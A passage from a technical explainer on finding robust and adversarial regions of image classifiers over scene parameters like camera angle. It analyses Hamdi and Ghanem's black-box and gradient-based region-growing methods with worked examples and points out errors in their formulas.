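# Finding the robust regions of a neural network with and without its gradients

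## What a robust region is and what a tester can see of a network

A robust region of a neural network is a set of inputs around one reference input on which the network keeps giving the right answer. Accuracy on a test set, the usual measure of an image classifier, is calculated on a fixed collection of pictures, so testers can learn little from it about what happens when the camera moves a few degrees. They therefore look for robust regions, starting from an input that the network gets right and working outwards to find how far it can change before the answer goes wrong. A black-box search uses only the network's outputs, while a white-box search also uses gradients, which measure how the output responds to small changes in the input.

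In *Towards Analyzing Semantic Robustness of Deep Neural Networks*, Hamdi and Ghanem (2019) rendered a 3D model of a teapot from viewpoints all the way round it. They passed the images to InceptionV3, a classifier trained on ImageNet, a large public collection of labelled photographs. The network's confidence in "teapot" was 100% at some angles, but a small turn of the camera reduced it to almost 0%. Other ImageNet networks behaved similarly, while researchers in the lab recognised the teapot from every angle.

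InceptionV3 is an old network, and some later models do much better. *A comparison between humans and AI at recognizing objects in unusual poses* (Ollikka, Abbas and colleagues, 2024) tested people and models on rotated objects with two names to choose from, so guessing scores 50%. The best of five pure-vision networks scored 70.1%, Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash 97.7%, and people with unlimited viewing time 98.9%. The gap is partly due to how the images were selected, since 45 of the 96 rotated images were included because another network had failed on them. On the other 51, the best pure-vision network reached 82%. The GPT-4, Claude and SigLIP models in the test also lost accuracy sharply on rotated objects. *Semantic Richness or Geometric Reasoning?* (2026) reports that in five vision encoders, including those of DINOv2 and Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the internal features drift further from those of the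 original picture as the picture is rotated further. This drift doesn't necessarily cause wrong answers, but it makes it unlikely that newer encoders simply ignore rotation.

### The score function and the box

The teapot experiment varies one quantity, the camera's angle around the object (its azimuth). A quantity of this kind, which generates the image, is a scene parameter; a pixel value is not one. Write $u = (u_1, \dots, u_n)$ for the $n$ scene parameters under study. A renderer $R$ turns a shape $S_z$ of class $z$ and a setting $u$ into an image, and the classifier $C$ turns the image into one score per class, with all the scores adding up to 1. The score function is the score of the correct class:

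$$f(u) = C_z(R(S_z, u)), \qquad 0 \le f(u) \le 1.$$

The shape and the class stay fixed, so $f$ depends only on the scene parameters. Hamdi and Ghanem mostly worked with two of them, azimuth from 0° to 360° and elevation from −10° to 90°.

With one or two parameters, a tester can plot $f$ everywhere. With $n$ parameters and $N$ values for each, the full map needs $N^n$ images, which soon becomes too many as $n$ grows. The tester can instead pick a reference input $u_0$ and look for a box around it, defined by a lower bound $a_i$ and an upper bound $b_i$ for each parameter. If $u_0$ is azimuth 60° and elevation 35°, the box might run from 40° to 80° in azimuth and from 20° to 45° in elevation. A box in $n$ parameters has $2^n$ corners, so this one has four.

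Most research on robustness varies pixels instead, within a ball of radius $\gamma$ around an image. If the radius limits the change in each pixel separately, the ball is a box with one dimension per pixel and sides of length $2\gamma$, so the definitions below apply to both settings. One number fixes the size of the pixel ball, whereas a search over scene parameters has to find $2n$ separate bounds.

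### Three senses of "robust"

Hamdi and Ghanem count a box as robust if the network does well in it on average. Their conditions are

$$\mathbb{E}_{u \sim D}[f(u)] \ge 1 - \epsilon_m, \qquad \mathrm{Var}[f(u)] \le \epsilon_v, \qquad u_0 \in D,$$

where $D$ is the box and the tester chooses the small thresholds $\epsilon_m$ and $\epsilon_v$. The condition on the mean keeps the score high, and the condition on the variance keeps it steady.

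Other papers count failures instead of averaging scores, and require the network to be correct in a stated share of cases. *Probabilistic Adversarial Training* (2026) traces this view to Webb and colleagues in 2018. An input fails when the raw output for some wrong class is at least as high as that for the right one, and robustness is the probability that a random input from the region does not fail. *Get Global Guarantees* (2025) requires the share of failing neighbours to be no more than $\kappa$, a number below one half. In *Understanding Local Robustness of Deep Neural Networks under Natural Variations*, Zhong, Tian and Ray (2020) use a sampled version, the share of an image's rotated and shifted copies that the network classifies correctly.

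Definitions of the share differ in what they count as a failure. Zhao (2025), in *Probabilistic Robustness in Deep Learning*, compares each answer with the network's own answer at the reference input, so a network that is consistently wrong counts as robust. *Probabilistic Robustness in Medical Image Classification* (2026) counts an answer as a failure if it differs from the true label, which matches the score function above, where $f$ is the score of the correct class. The share also depends on how often each input occurs. A region that fills one per cent of a box by volume may contain much more than one per cent of the images a particular camera takes. *Non-Parametric Probabilistic Robustness* (2025) addresses the case where the distribution of inputs is unknown.

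In the remaining sense, a region is robust only if the network is right at every point in it. *A Formalization of Robustness for Deep Neural Networks* (Dreossi, Ghosh and colleagues, 2019) defines a counterexample as an input that belongs to the allowed set, lies within a given distance of the reference input, and changes the network's behaviour by at least a given amount. The region is robust if no counterexample exists. A single failure is enough to refute a claim of robustness, but proving one requires a verifier, a program that works from the network's weights, because no finite number of correct answers is enough.

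The three senses give different results for a box where $f = 0.99$ except on 1% of its volume, where $f = 0$. In the azimuth and elevation box above, that 1% is a patch of about 3° by 3°. The mean score is $0.99 \times 0.99 = 0.980$. The mean of $f^2$ is $0.99 \times 0.99^2 = 0.9703$, and subtracting the square of the mean score, 0.9606, leaves a variance of 0.0097. The table compares this box with two others, each with a constant score, for a tester who chooses $\epsilon_m = 0.02$ and $\epsilon_v = 0.01$ and requires at least 95% correct answers.

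| Score in the box | Mean | Variance | Robust on average | At least 95% correct | Correct at every point |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99, but 0 on 1% of the volume | 0.980 | 0.0097 | yes | yes | no |
| 0.98 everywhere | 0.980 | 0 | yes | yes | yes |
| 0.60 everywhere | 0.600 | 0 | no | yes | yes |

The boxes in the top two rows have nearly the same mean, and only the variance separates them. A tester who lowered $\epsilon_v$ to 0.005 would reject the box with the patch of failures. But any threshold above zero accepts a box with a small enough patch, because a patch that fills a small share $p$ of such a box contributes a variance of roughly $p$. Random sampling can also miss small patches. If a patch fills 1% of the box, 100 random points all miss it with probability $0.99^{100}$, or about 37%.

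In the bottom row, the network is right at every point of the box, because the scores add up to 1 and a class with a score above one half must be the top choice. The box still fails the average test badly, so correctness everywhere does not imply a high average score. A high average score does limit failures, though loosely. Wherever the network is wrong, $f$ is at most one half, so a box with a mean of at least $1 - \epsilon_m$ can contain failures on at most $2\epsilon_m$ of its volume, here 4%.

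Zhao argues that security calls for a network to be correct at every point in the region, because an attacker searches for a single bad input, but that for ordinary use it is enough to keep the share of failures below an acceptable level. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) makes a related argument about training, that the worst-case standard is conservative, the average-case standard is brittle, and tolerating a small proportion of failures is a middle course. The case for tolerating failures is persuasive if inputs are scattered over the region. It is less persuasive for a fixed camera whose angle falls inside the patch where the network fails, because that camera gets the same wrong answer every time, even though the network is right on the other 99% of the region.

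However, requiring a network to be correct everywhere in a box can be too strict. *Not all Views are Created Equal* (2024), which examines nine vision models, includes a painting whose structure disappears at certain angles. If a box includes such an angle, a failure there may be due to the picture rather than the network.

### Regions where the network fails

A tester may also want to know how far a failure extends. An adversarial region is a box on which the network keeps giving the correct class a low score, and finding one needs no new method. The quantity $1 - f$ is the total score of all the wrong classes, so the tester runs the same search on $1 - f$. The condition on the mean becomes $\mathbb{E}[f] \le \epsilon_m$. The condition on the variance stays as it was, because $1 - f$ and $f$ have the same variance. (Hamdi and Ghanem's written definition of an adversarial region asks for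 a variance of at least $\epsilon_v$, which contradicts their own statement that the two searches are the same. The inequality is probably a slip.)

The search on $1 - f$ has to start from an input where the network already fails. In the box with the 1% patch, a search that starts inside the patch can recover the patch's extent, since $1 - f$ equals 1 throughout it. Elsewhere in the box, $1 - f$ is only 0.01, so a small box grown there fails the condition on the mean. A small set of failures enclosed by a robust region is a hole, and a tester who does not yet know of a hole has no starting point for growing a box around it.

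### Forward passes, backward passes and gradients

A forward pass is one evaluation of the network on one input. Starting from the image, each layer computes its values from those of the layer before, and the last layer outputs the class scores. Evaluating $f$ at one setting of the scene parameters requires rendering one image and running one forward pass.

A backward pass runs through the same layers in reverse. It starts from one output, applies the chain rule of calculus layer by layer (the procedure is backpropagation), and ends with the gradient of that output with respect to the input. For the score function the gradient is the list of slopes

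$$\nabla f(u) = \left( \frac{\partial f}{\partial u_1}, \dots, \frac{\partial f}{\partial u_n} \right).$$

If the slope in azimuth is −0.05 per degree, turning the camera by one degree lowers the score by about 0.05. One backward pass gives all $n$ slopes. Getting slopes for scene parameters as well as pixels requires applying the chain rule back through the renderer, so Hamdi and Ghanem used a differentiable renderer.

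A gradient describes the score only very close to one input. In the box with the patch of failures, the gradient is zero wherever the score is level at 0.99, so it gives no information there about the failures a few degrees away.

### What a tester can get at

Access to a network comes in four levels, and the level limits which sense of robustness a tester can check.

- **Label only.** The tester submits an input and receives the name of the predicted class. This is enough to estimate the share of failures, but not to compute a mean score.
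- **Scores.** The tester also receives the confidence in each class, and so can read $f$ itself. Hamdi and Ghanem's black-box searches work at this level. So does the main experiment in *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model* (2026), where the auditor could call a function that returned a model's log-odds (a score on another scale) for any inputs it chose, and could reach neither the weights nor the files.
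- **Gradient with respect to the input.** The tester can run backward passes as well as forward ones. White-box box growth needs this much.
- **Full access.** The tester holds the weights and can read the activations inside the network. Verifiers need the weights.

Gradients alone do not prove that a region is free of failures, because they add information only at the points the tester tries. Without a separate bound on how fast the score can change, the tester cannot rule out failures between those points. A tester who sees only scores can also estimate the gradient by changing each of the $n$ parameters slightly in turn and comparing the scores, which takes $n + 1$ forward passes. Dreossi and colleagues describe an attack that estimates gradients from outputs in a similar way.

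The names for these levels are not standard. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) places log-probabilities under "grey-box" access, so a search that needs scores would be grey-box there, though Hamdi and Ghanem call it black-box. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026) uses "grey-box" to refer to the logs and prompts of a deployed system. Zhong and colleagues have a "white-box" tool that uses no gradients but needs full access because it reads the activations of the network's second-to-last layer.

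An outside user of a commercial model usually sees its labels or text, and sometimes its scores. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) describes black-box access as typical of most current third-party evaluations. According to *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (2026), teams inside a company may have full access while external researchers can often only query the model, and competition is making companies more restrictive. Open releases are the large exception, since anyone who downloads the weights of a Llama 4, Qwen or DeepSeek model has full access to it. The image classifiers in Hamdi and Ghanem's experiments are also fully accessible because they came from public PyTorch implementations.

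Even full access to the classifier may not be enough to compute the gradient with respect to a scene parameter such as camera angle. A backward pass through the network gives the gradient of the score with respect to each pixel, but extending it to the camera angle requires a differentiable renderer, which isn't available for a photograph of a real teapot. A tester with a real camera and a downloaded network therefore still has to move the camera to find out how the score changes with the angle.

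## Growing a region from outputs alone

Hamdi and Ghanem's definition of a robust region limits the mean and the variance of the score in a box, but it sets no minimum size. A box a hundredth of a degree wide around a well-recognised reference input satisfies it, and such a box is useless to a tester. So Hamdi and Ghanem start from a tiny box and enlarge it step by step. They choose a loss $L(a, b)$, a number that depends on where the bounds are, and move both bounds in the direction that lowers it:

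$$a \leftarrow a - \eta \frac{\partial L}{\partial a}, \qquad b \leftarrow b - \eta \frac{\partial L}{\partial b},$$

where the learning rate $\eta$ sets the size of the step. This is gradient descent, but it does not make the search white-box. The slopes in these formulas are slopes of the loss with respect to the bounds, and with the right loss a tester can compute them from scores alone, without any backward pass.

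### Why area alone is not enough

With one scene parameter, the simplest loss is minus the area under the score between $a$ and $b$, so that lowering the loss raises the area. (Maximising the mean score would not work, because the box with the highest mean is a sliver around the single best angle.) The Leibniz rule of calculus gives the slopes of the area:

$$\frac{\partial}{\partial b} \int_a^b f(u)\,du = f(b), \qquad \frac{\partial}{\partial a} \int_a^b f(u)\,du = -f(a).$$

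Moving $b$ outwards by a small amount only adds a thin strip of height $f(b)$, so the slope is the score at the bound. Each step of the search needs two scores, one at each end.

Scores are never negative, so the bounds never move inwards. Hamdi and Ghanem use a constant score $c$ to prove that the bounds can diverge. After $k$ steps, $a$ and $b$ have each moved outwards by $\eta k c$, which grows without limit. The same problem occurs when scores vary, because the softmax function, which turns a classifier's raw outputs into scores, gives every class a score above zero. The bounds therefore move more slowly where the network fails, but they don't stop. At $\eta = 0.1$, a bound moves 0.09° per step where the score is 0.9 and 0.002° per step where it is 0.02.

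### The naive method

The naive method adds a penalty on the size of the box:

$$L = -\int_a^b f(u)\,du + \frac{\lambda}{2}(b-a)^2,$$

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial a} = f(a) - \lambda(b-a), \qquad \frac{\partial L}{\partial b} = -f(b) + \lambda(b-a).$$

Each bound now moves outwards while the score there is larger than $\lambda$ times the width of the box, and inwards when it is smaller. Growth stops where

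$$f(a) = f(b) = \lambda(b-a).$$

Since no score is larger than 1, the box can't settle at a width above $1/\lambda$. Hamdi and Ghanem set $\lambda = 0.1$, which limits the width to 10 units. They do not state the unit, but it is probably degrees. Their rule of thumb is to set the learning rate to 0.001 of the parameter's range, and their learning rate of 0.1 is 0.001 of the 100° range in elevation. If the unit is degrees, a network that recognised an object with full confidence from all 360° of azimuth would still get a box only 10° wide.

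On any wide stretch of constant score $c$, the computed width is $c/\lambda$, regardless of the stretch's actual width. The result therefore depends mostly on $\lambda$, which Hamdi and Ghanem chose by trying values and keeping one that detected regions they already knew to be robust. Their values range from 0.07 to 0.1, which correspond to maximum widths of 14.3 and 10 units.

The stopping rule also doesn't determine the position of the box. Where the score is flat, the box grows evenly around $u_0$, so two reference inputs in the same robust region give different boxes. In searches from four starting angles, reported in Hamdi and Ghanem's supplement, the naive method returned different bounds within the same region, while the methods that use an outer band returned the same bounds from each start.

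### Comparing the inside with an outer band

The idea of an outer band comes from video analysis. *AutoLoc* (Shou, Gao and colleagues, 2018) finds when an action starts and ends in a long video, using training videos labelled only as a whole. A classifier gives each moment of the video an activation, which is high where the action seems to be happening. A fixed activation threshold works badly, because a high threshold splits an action at brief dips and a low one includes background before and after it. *AutoLoc* instead minimises the average activation in a margin around each candidate segment minus the average activation inside the segment.

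Hamdi and Ghanem put a similar band around the box. Its outer edges are

$$A = a - \alpha\,\frac{b-a}{2}, \qquad B = b + \alpha\,\frac{b-a}{2},$$

and they set $\alpha = 0.05$, so the band on each side is 2.5% as wide as the box. Their aim is to make the ratio of the area in the band to the area inside as small as possible, hence the name outer-inner ratio, or OIR.

Ratios are hard to minimise directly, so Hamdi and Ghanem use Dinkelbach's method, which replaces the ratio $N/D$ with the difference $N - \mu D$. (They write $\lambda$ for both this factor and the size penalty, so we use $\mu$ for the factor.) The two problems have the same solution only when $\mu$ equals the lowest achievable ratio, which is not known in advance. *QUBO-Based Calibration for Regression Trees* (2026) describes the standard procedure for finding it, which minimises $N - \mu D$ for the current $\mu$, resets $\mu$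 to the ratio at that solution, and repeats until the minimum reaches zero.

OIR_B, the black-box version, skips this iteration and fixes $\mu = 1$. The loss becomes the area in the band minus the area inside:

$$L = \int_A^a f\,du + \int_b^B f\,du - \int_a^b f\,du = \int_A^B f\,du - 2\int_a^b f\,du.$$

The Leibniz rule applies again, but $A$ and $B$ now depend on both bounds. Moving $b$ outwards by one unit moves $B$ outwards by $1 + \alpha/2$ and $A$ outwards by $\alpha/2$, because the whole box has become wider. The slopes are

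$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial b} = f(B) - 2f(b) + \frac{\alpha}{2}\,\big[f(A) + f(B)\big],$$

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial a} = 2f(a) - f(A) - \frac{\alpha}{2}\,\big[f(A) + f(B)\big],$$

and the upper bound stops where

$$2f(b) = \left(1+\frac{\alpha}{2}\right) f(B) + \frac{\alpha}{2} f(A).$$

If the profile is symmetric, $f(A) = f(B)$ and the rule simplifies to $f(B) = 2f(b)/(1+\alpha)$, or about $1.9\,f(b)$. The box stops where the score just outside it is nearly twice the score at its edge, the opposite of what one would expect from a method meant to find high scores surrounded by low ones. When the score drops at the edge of a robust region, $f(B)$ falls before $f(b)$ does, and the box grows faster for a while. It stops only after its edge has moved into a dip and the outer edge of the band has reached the far side, where the score is rising again.

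This happens because OIR_B compares areas, whereas Shou and colleagues compared averages. A thin band has a small area whatever the score in it, so the area inside dominates the loss. On a constant score $c$ the loss is $-(1-\alpha)\,c\,(b-a)$, which keeps falling as the box widens. OIR_B therefore diverges, at 95% of the speed, on the same constant score that Hamdi and Ghanem used to show that area alone diverges. The box then stops growing only when the steps run out. With their settings of $\eta = 0.1$ and 800 steps, a network with a perfect score everywhere gets a box that reaches 76° on each side.

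Fixing $\mu$ at 1 does at least let the box grow. For a general $\mu$ the left side of the stopping rule is $(1+\mu) f(b)$, so on a level stretch the bounds move outwards only if $\mu$ is larger than $\alpha$. The ratio of band to inside on a level stretch is exactly $\alpha$, so a tester who reset $\mu$ to the current ratio after every small step would never leave the starting box. The full iteration avoids this if it finds the best box overall in each round, but a search by small steps does not do that. A difference of averages is also zero on a level stretch, but Shou and colleagues could tolerate this because their candidate segments started at several different lengths.

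### An example

The following score profile is invented for illustration and is symmetric about 0°. The score is 0.9 out to 30°, falls linearly to 0.3 at 40°, and stays at 0.3 out to 60°. It then falls to 0.02 at 70°, rises to 0.8 at 80°, and stays there. Suppose no other class scores above 0.3 between 40° and 60°, so the network still classifies the object correctly there. This profile has a strong region in the middle, a weak region on each side of it, and a failure around 70°.

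From $u_0 = 0$, the naive method with $\lambda = 0.1$ stops where $0.9 = 0.1\,(b-a)$. The resulting box is 9° wide, centered on $u_0$, and covers 15% of the 60°-wide strong region. A tester could get the whole region by setting $\lambda = 0.9/60 = 0.015$, but would need to know the region's width already to choose that value.

If the box starts at $u_0 = 35°$, on the slope, the score is higher on its left side than on its right. The left bound therefore moves out further, and the box drifts towards the middle. After 800 steps at $\eta = 0.1$ it runs from about 23° to 31°, and with more steps it settles between 21° and 30°. The box no longer contains the reference input, although the definition requires it to.

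OIR_B from $u_0 = 0$ grows past the edge of the strong region at 30° and right across the weak one. By symmetry $B = 1.05\,b$, and near 70° the bound is on the falling line while $B$ is on the rising one. The stopping rule becomes

$$2\,(1.98 - 0.028\,b) = 1.05\,(0.0819\,b - 5.44),$$

which gives $b \approx 68.1°$ and $B \approx 71.5°$. The score is 0.073 at the bound and 0.139 at the outer edge of the band, a ratio of 1.9.

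The box takes a long time to reach 68.1° because the speed of each bound depends on the score. A bound moves about 0.086° per step in the strong region but only 0.029° in the weak one. After 800 steps the box has reached about 48° on each side, and it needs roughly 1,600 steps to come within 0.1° of 68.1°.

| Search from $u_0 = 0$ | Reach on each side | Mean score | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive, $\lambda = 0.1$ | 4.5° | 0.90 | 0 |
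| OIR_B after 800 steps | 48° | 0.74 | 0.06 |
| OIR_B run to convergence | 68.1° | 0.59 | 0.09 |

The converged OIR_B box outlines fairly well where the network can still recognise the object, but its mean score of 0.59 is far below the high, steady score in the definition. Minimising the ratio would leave two resting points on this profile, one at about 39.8° and a better one at about 67.5°. The difference of averages also has a resting point just short of 40°. In both cases the search would have to start from a box whose band already touched the slope. Hamdi and Ghanem fix $\mu$ at 1, which removes the resting point at the lower end of the first slope, the one a tester interested in strong regions would want.

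### Several parameters

With two parameters the box is a rectangle. Moving its right-hand edge outwards adds a strip along the whole edge, so the slope of the naive loss now contains an integral:

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial b_1} = -\int_{a_2}^{b_2} f(b_1, v)\,dv + \lambda(b_1 - a_1).$$

A tester can't evaluate the score at every point of an edge. Hamdi and Ghanem therefore use the trapezoid rule, which replaces the curve between two points with a straight line:

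$$\int_{a_2}^{b_2} f(b_1, v)\,dv \approx (b_2 - a_2)\,\frac{f(b_1, a_2) + f(b_1, b_2)}{2}.$$

Only the scores at the two corners remain. With $n$ parameters, each bound $b_k$ belongs to a face of the box that has $2^{n-1}$ corners. Write $r_i = b_i - a_i$ for the widths and $\bar f_k$ for the average score at the corners of that face. The slope for the naive method is then

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial b_k} \approx -\Big(\prod_{i \neq k} r_i\Big)\,\bar f_k + \lambda r_k.$$

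For OIR_B, let $\bar q_k$ be the average score at the corners of the corresponding face of the outer box, and $\bar q_k'$ the average on the opposite face. Then

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial b_k} \approx \Big(\prod_{i \neq k} r_i\Big)\left[(1+\alpha)^{n-1}\left(\Big(1+\frac{\alpha}{2}\Big)\bar q_k + \frac{\alpha}{2}\,\bar q_k'\right) - 2\bar f_k\right].$$

The slopes for the lower bounds are mirror images of these. Setting $n = 1$ gives back the earlier formulas, which involve no approximation.

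Hamdi and Ghanem differentiate the exact loss before approximating the result, so their expression contains only scores. In their supplement, they also do the reverse, applying the trapezoid rule to the loss and then differentiating. That version contains $f'(a)$ and $f'(b)$, so the tester would need the network's gradient (or an estimate of it) at each bound.

For a smooth function on a single interval, Oregon State University's *Lecture 19* (2026) bounds the approximation's error by $M(b-a)^3/12$, where $M$ is the largest size of the second derivative. Doubling the length of an edge can therefore make the error eight times as large. Hamdi and Ghanem's estimate has 48 in the denominator instead of 12, which makes it too small by a factor of four. By the formula in the Encyclopedia of Mathematics' *Trapezium formula*, 48 would be correct if they split the interval into two equal parts, but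 they don't split it.

The error can be very large on long edges. Suppose the score along one edge of a rectangle follows the example profile from −68.1° to 68.1°. The true average along the edge is 0.59, but both corners score 0.073, so the trapezoid rule returns about an eighth of the true integral. Evaluating only the corners also misses anything between them, including holes. GeoRobust, a later black-box method in *Towards Verifying the Geometric Robustness of Large-scale Neural Networks* (2023), searches a fixed box for the worst case by repeatedly dividing it into smaller boxes and evaluating new points inside them.

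The paper's general formula for the naive method almost certainly has its penalty signs reversed by a writing error. For $n$ parameters, the penalty terms are $+\lambda r$ for the lower bounds and $-\lambda r$ for the upper ones, the opposite of the one-parameter formulas. With these signs, the penalty pushes the bounds outwards, and faster as the box gets larger, so it makes the divergence worse. The supplement has the correct signs for two parameters but the reversed ones in the general case. The two-parameter version is the one to follow when implementing the method.

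Even with the right signs, the limit of $1/\lambda$ on the width holds only for one parameter. On a square of side $r$ with a constant score $c$, the loss is $(\lambda - c)\,r^2$. The area and the penalty both grow as $r^2$, so if $c$ is above $\lambda$, the square grows until it reaches lower scores. It stops only when the average corner score on each edge has fallen to $\lambda$, here 0.1. These formulas alone do not explain why the naive method usually found smaller regions than the OIR methods, a result Hamdi and Ghanem report and illustrate with both one and two parameters.

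With three parameters, the naive method becomes sensitive to the size of the starting box. A cube with sides of length $r$ in a region of constant score $c$ grows only if $c\,r^2$ is larger than $\lambda r$. At a score of 0.9, a cube with sides under 0.11 units shrinks away, while a larger one keeps growing as long as the score stays high.

OIR_B has a different problem, which appears only with many parameters. With $n$ parameters, the outer box has $(1+\alpha)^n$ times the volume of the inner one. If the score is constant, the bounds move outwards only when this factor is below 2. With $\alpha = 0.05$, it is 1.98 for 14 parameters and 2.08 for 15. With 15 or more parameters, OIR_B would therefore shrink the box even if the network were perfect, unless the tester chose a smaller $\alpha$. Hamdi and Ghanem tested one and two parameters, so they would not have run into either problem.

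### No step checks the definition

The pseudocode for OIR_B takes the score function, the shape, the reference input, the number of steps, the learning rate, $\alpha$ and a small starting half-width. At each step it evaluates the score at the corners of the inner and outer boxes, computes the slopes, moves the bounds, and updates the widths and the volume. After the last step it returns the bounds. The thresholds $\epsilon_m$ and $\epsilon_v$ from the definition are not among the inputs, and no line computes a mean or a variance or compares one with a threshold. (The pseudocode has slips of its own. It starts both bounds at the same point, and it computes the widths as $a - b$ where the text has $b - a$.)

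Hamdi and Ghanem give no pseudocode for the naive method, but its update uses only corner scores, widths and $\lambda$. They list experimental values for the learning rate, the number of steps, $\lambda$, $\alpha$ and $\beta$ (a setting of OIR_W, the white-box version), but not for $\epsilon_m$ or $\epsilon_v$.

Either method can return a box that doesn't satisfy the definition, so the tester still has to check it. In the example, both methods return a box around 0°, but the score there never goes above 0.9, so a tester who requires a mean score of at least 0.98 has to reject any such box. The simplest check is to evaluate the score at random points inside the finished box, estimate the mean and variance, and reject or shrink the box if either is out of range. This needs only scores, so the search stays black-box.

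## Growing a region with gradients

OIR_B compares the score at each bound with the score a little further out. OIR_W, the white-box version, uses the network's gradient at the bound instead. Hamdi and Ghanem propose it for differentiable functions and expect it to give "more intelligent regions" than regions surrounded by scores near zero.

### From a band to a derivative

Both methods start from the same loss, the area in the outer band minus $\mu$ times the area inside. OIR_B fixes $\mu$ at 1. OIR_W sets $\mu = \alpha/\beta$, where $\alpha$ is still the relative width of the band and $\beta$ is a new setting, the emphasis factor. Multiplying the loss by $\beta/\alpha$ leaves its resting points where they were and gives

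$$L = \frac{\beta}{\alpha}\left(\int_A^a f\,du + \int_b^B f\,du\right) - \int_a^b f\,du.$$

In this form OIR_B is simply the case $\beta = \alpha$. The Leibniz rule gives the slope for the upper bound:

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial b} = \beta\,\frac{f(B) - f(b)}{\alpha} + \frac{\beta}{2}\,\big[f(A) + f(B)\big] - f(b).$$

Now let $\alpha$ shrink to zero while $\beta$ stays fixed. The band becomes infinitely thin, so $f(A)$ and $f(B)$ in the middle term turn into $f(a)$ and $f(b)$. The first term is a small difference divided by a small number. Since $B$ lies $\alpha(b-a)/2$ beyond $b$,

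$$\frac{f(B) - f(b)}{\alpha} = \frac{b-a}{2}\cdot\frac{f(B) - f(b)}{B - b} \;\longrightarrow\; \frac{b-a}{2}\,f'(b).$$

The difference across the band has become a derivative, and the updates are

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial b} = \frac{\beta}{2}\,\big[(b-a)f'(b) + f(a)\big] - \left(1 - \frac{\beta}{2}\right) f(b),$$

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial a} = \frac{\beta}{2}\,\big[(b-a)f'(a) - f(b)\big] + \left(1 - \frac{\beta}{2}\right) f(a).$$

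The paper's formula for the lower bound has $+f(b)$ where the one here has $-f(b)$. The plus is a mistake, since the preceding line in the supplement has the minus sign. It has little effect at $\beta = 0.0009$, the value Hamdi and Ghanem used, but at $\beta = 0.5$ it would make the lower bound move outwards twice as fast as the upper bound when the score is constant.

The thin band also has a simple loss of its own:

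$$L = -\int_a^b f\,du + \beta\,(b-a)\,\frac{f(a)+f(b)}{2}.$$

Like the naive method, OIR_W maximises the area minus a penalty. The naive penalty depends only on the width of the box. The OIR_W penalty is the width times the average score at the two ends, so the penalty for a wide box is small if the scores at its ends are low.

At $\beta = 0$ the penalty disappears, so the search maximises area alone and diverges. A small $\beta$ doesn't prevent this. Where the score is a constant $c$, the slope for the upper bound is $-(1-\beta)c$, so the box keeps growing, only slightly more slowly.

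The loss also differs greatly from the ratio it was derived from. As the band thins, the ratio of band to inside, divided by $\alpha$, tends to the average score at the ends divided by the mean score inside. Dinkelbach's method would set $1/\beta$ to the lowest value this quotient can take. That value is below 1 whenever some box has ends that score lower than its inside, so $\beta$ would have to be above 1. But with $\beta$ above 1, a box on a level stretch shrinks, so the search could never start. At $\beta = 0.0009$, the quotient would have to be about 1,100, so in practice OIR_W maximises area with a very light penalty on high scores at the ends.

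### What the gradient term does

At each step the upper bound moves outwards by

$$\eta\left[\left(1-\frac{\beta}{2}\right) f(b) - \frac{\beta}{2}f(a) - \frac{\beta}{2}(b-a)f'(b)\right].$$

Where the score falls in the outward direction, $f'(b)$ is negative, so the last term, the gradient term, pushes the bound further outward. The term is zero where the score is flat and pushes the bound back where the score rises again. A bound can therefore move into a valley and settle at the bottom if the far side is steep enough for the gradient term to outweigh the score.

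The search moves faster as the score drops, even though it is looking for high scores, because of the penalty. Moving the ends of a box to a lower score reduces the penalty across its whole width, so the reduction is larger for a wider box.

If the profile is symmetric about the middle of the box, $f(a) = f(b)$ and $b - a = 2b$. The bound then rests where

$$\beta\,b\,f'(b) = (1-\beta)\,f(b).$$

With $\beta$ between 0 and 1 and a positive score, this requires a positive $f'(b)$. So OIR_W cannot stop at the outer edge of a strong region if the score falls to a lower shelf beyond it. Like OIR_B, it is biased toward valleys.

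### The example profile again

The invented profile from the black-box searches has a valley at 70°, where the score is 0.02, and then rises by 0.078 per degree. The figures below come from applying the formulas to that profile, not from Hamdi and Ghanem's experiments.

With $\beta = 0.01$ and a starting value of $u_0 = 0$, the bound settles at 70°, oscillating by a few thousandths of a degree. Just inside 70°, the score and the gradient push the bound outwards about equally, with contributions of 0.0198 and 0.0196. Just outside 70°, the gradient pushes it inwards with a contribution of 0.0546, which outweighs the score's. The box has a mean score of 0.58 and a variance of 0.10, almost the same as OIR_B's converged box, which reaches 68.1°.

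With $\beta = 0.0009$ the gradient's inward push beyond 70° is only 0.0049, against an outward push of 0.0200 from the score. The bound crosses the valley, climbs the far side and carries on across the next plateau. The smallest $\beta$ that holds it is

$$\beta = \frac{0.02}{0.02 + 70 \times 0.078} \approx 0.0036,$$

about four times the value in the paper.

A deeper or steeper valley would stop the bound even at $\beta = 0.0009$. With the same slope on the far side, the score at the bottom would have to be below about 0.005. If the score rose by 0.25 per degree there, the limit would be about 0.016. Some real valleys are this deep or steep, since InceptionV3's confidence in the teapot falls to almost zero within a small turn of the camera. But the gradient was supposed to do better than find regions surrounded by scores near zero. Stopping the bound at shallower valleys requires a much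 larger $\beta$. In the example, $\beta = 0.1$ would stop a bound at a valley with a score as high as 0.6 if the far side rose equally fast.

None of this has happened by the time the search ends. With a learning rate of 0.1, the box has reached 48.5° on each side after 800 steps, whether $\beta$ is 0.01, 0.0009 or zero. At the paper's $\beta$, removing the gradient would move the final bounds by at most a few hundredths of a degree. The search with $\beta = 0.01$ takes roughly 1,950 steps to reach 70°. A learning rate of 1 would cut this to about 200, because the steps near the valley would still be only about 0.04° long.

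These step counts assume that the search works in degrees, which it probably does. If it worked in radians, the first steps would be about 5° long and 800 steps would be plenty. Hamdi and Ghanem's code would show which unit it uses. Ecosyste.ms, a catalogue of open-source software, lists the code as a public GitHub repository of Jupyter notebooks, last updated in August 2020. The threshold for $\beta$ is the same in either unit, because $(b-a)f'(b)$ is a width times a change per unit of width, so the unit cancels.

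### A gradient with the opposite sign

The supplement's other gradient-based loss, which applies the trapezoid rule before differentiating, behaves quite differently. Without its size penalty, the loss and its slope are

$$L = -(b-a)\,\frac{f(a)+f(b)}{2}, \qquad \frac{\partial L}{\partial b} = -\frac{f(a)+f(b)}{2} - \frac{b-a}{2}\,f'(b).$$

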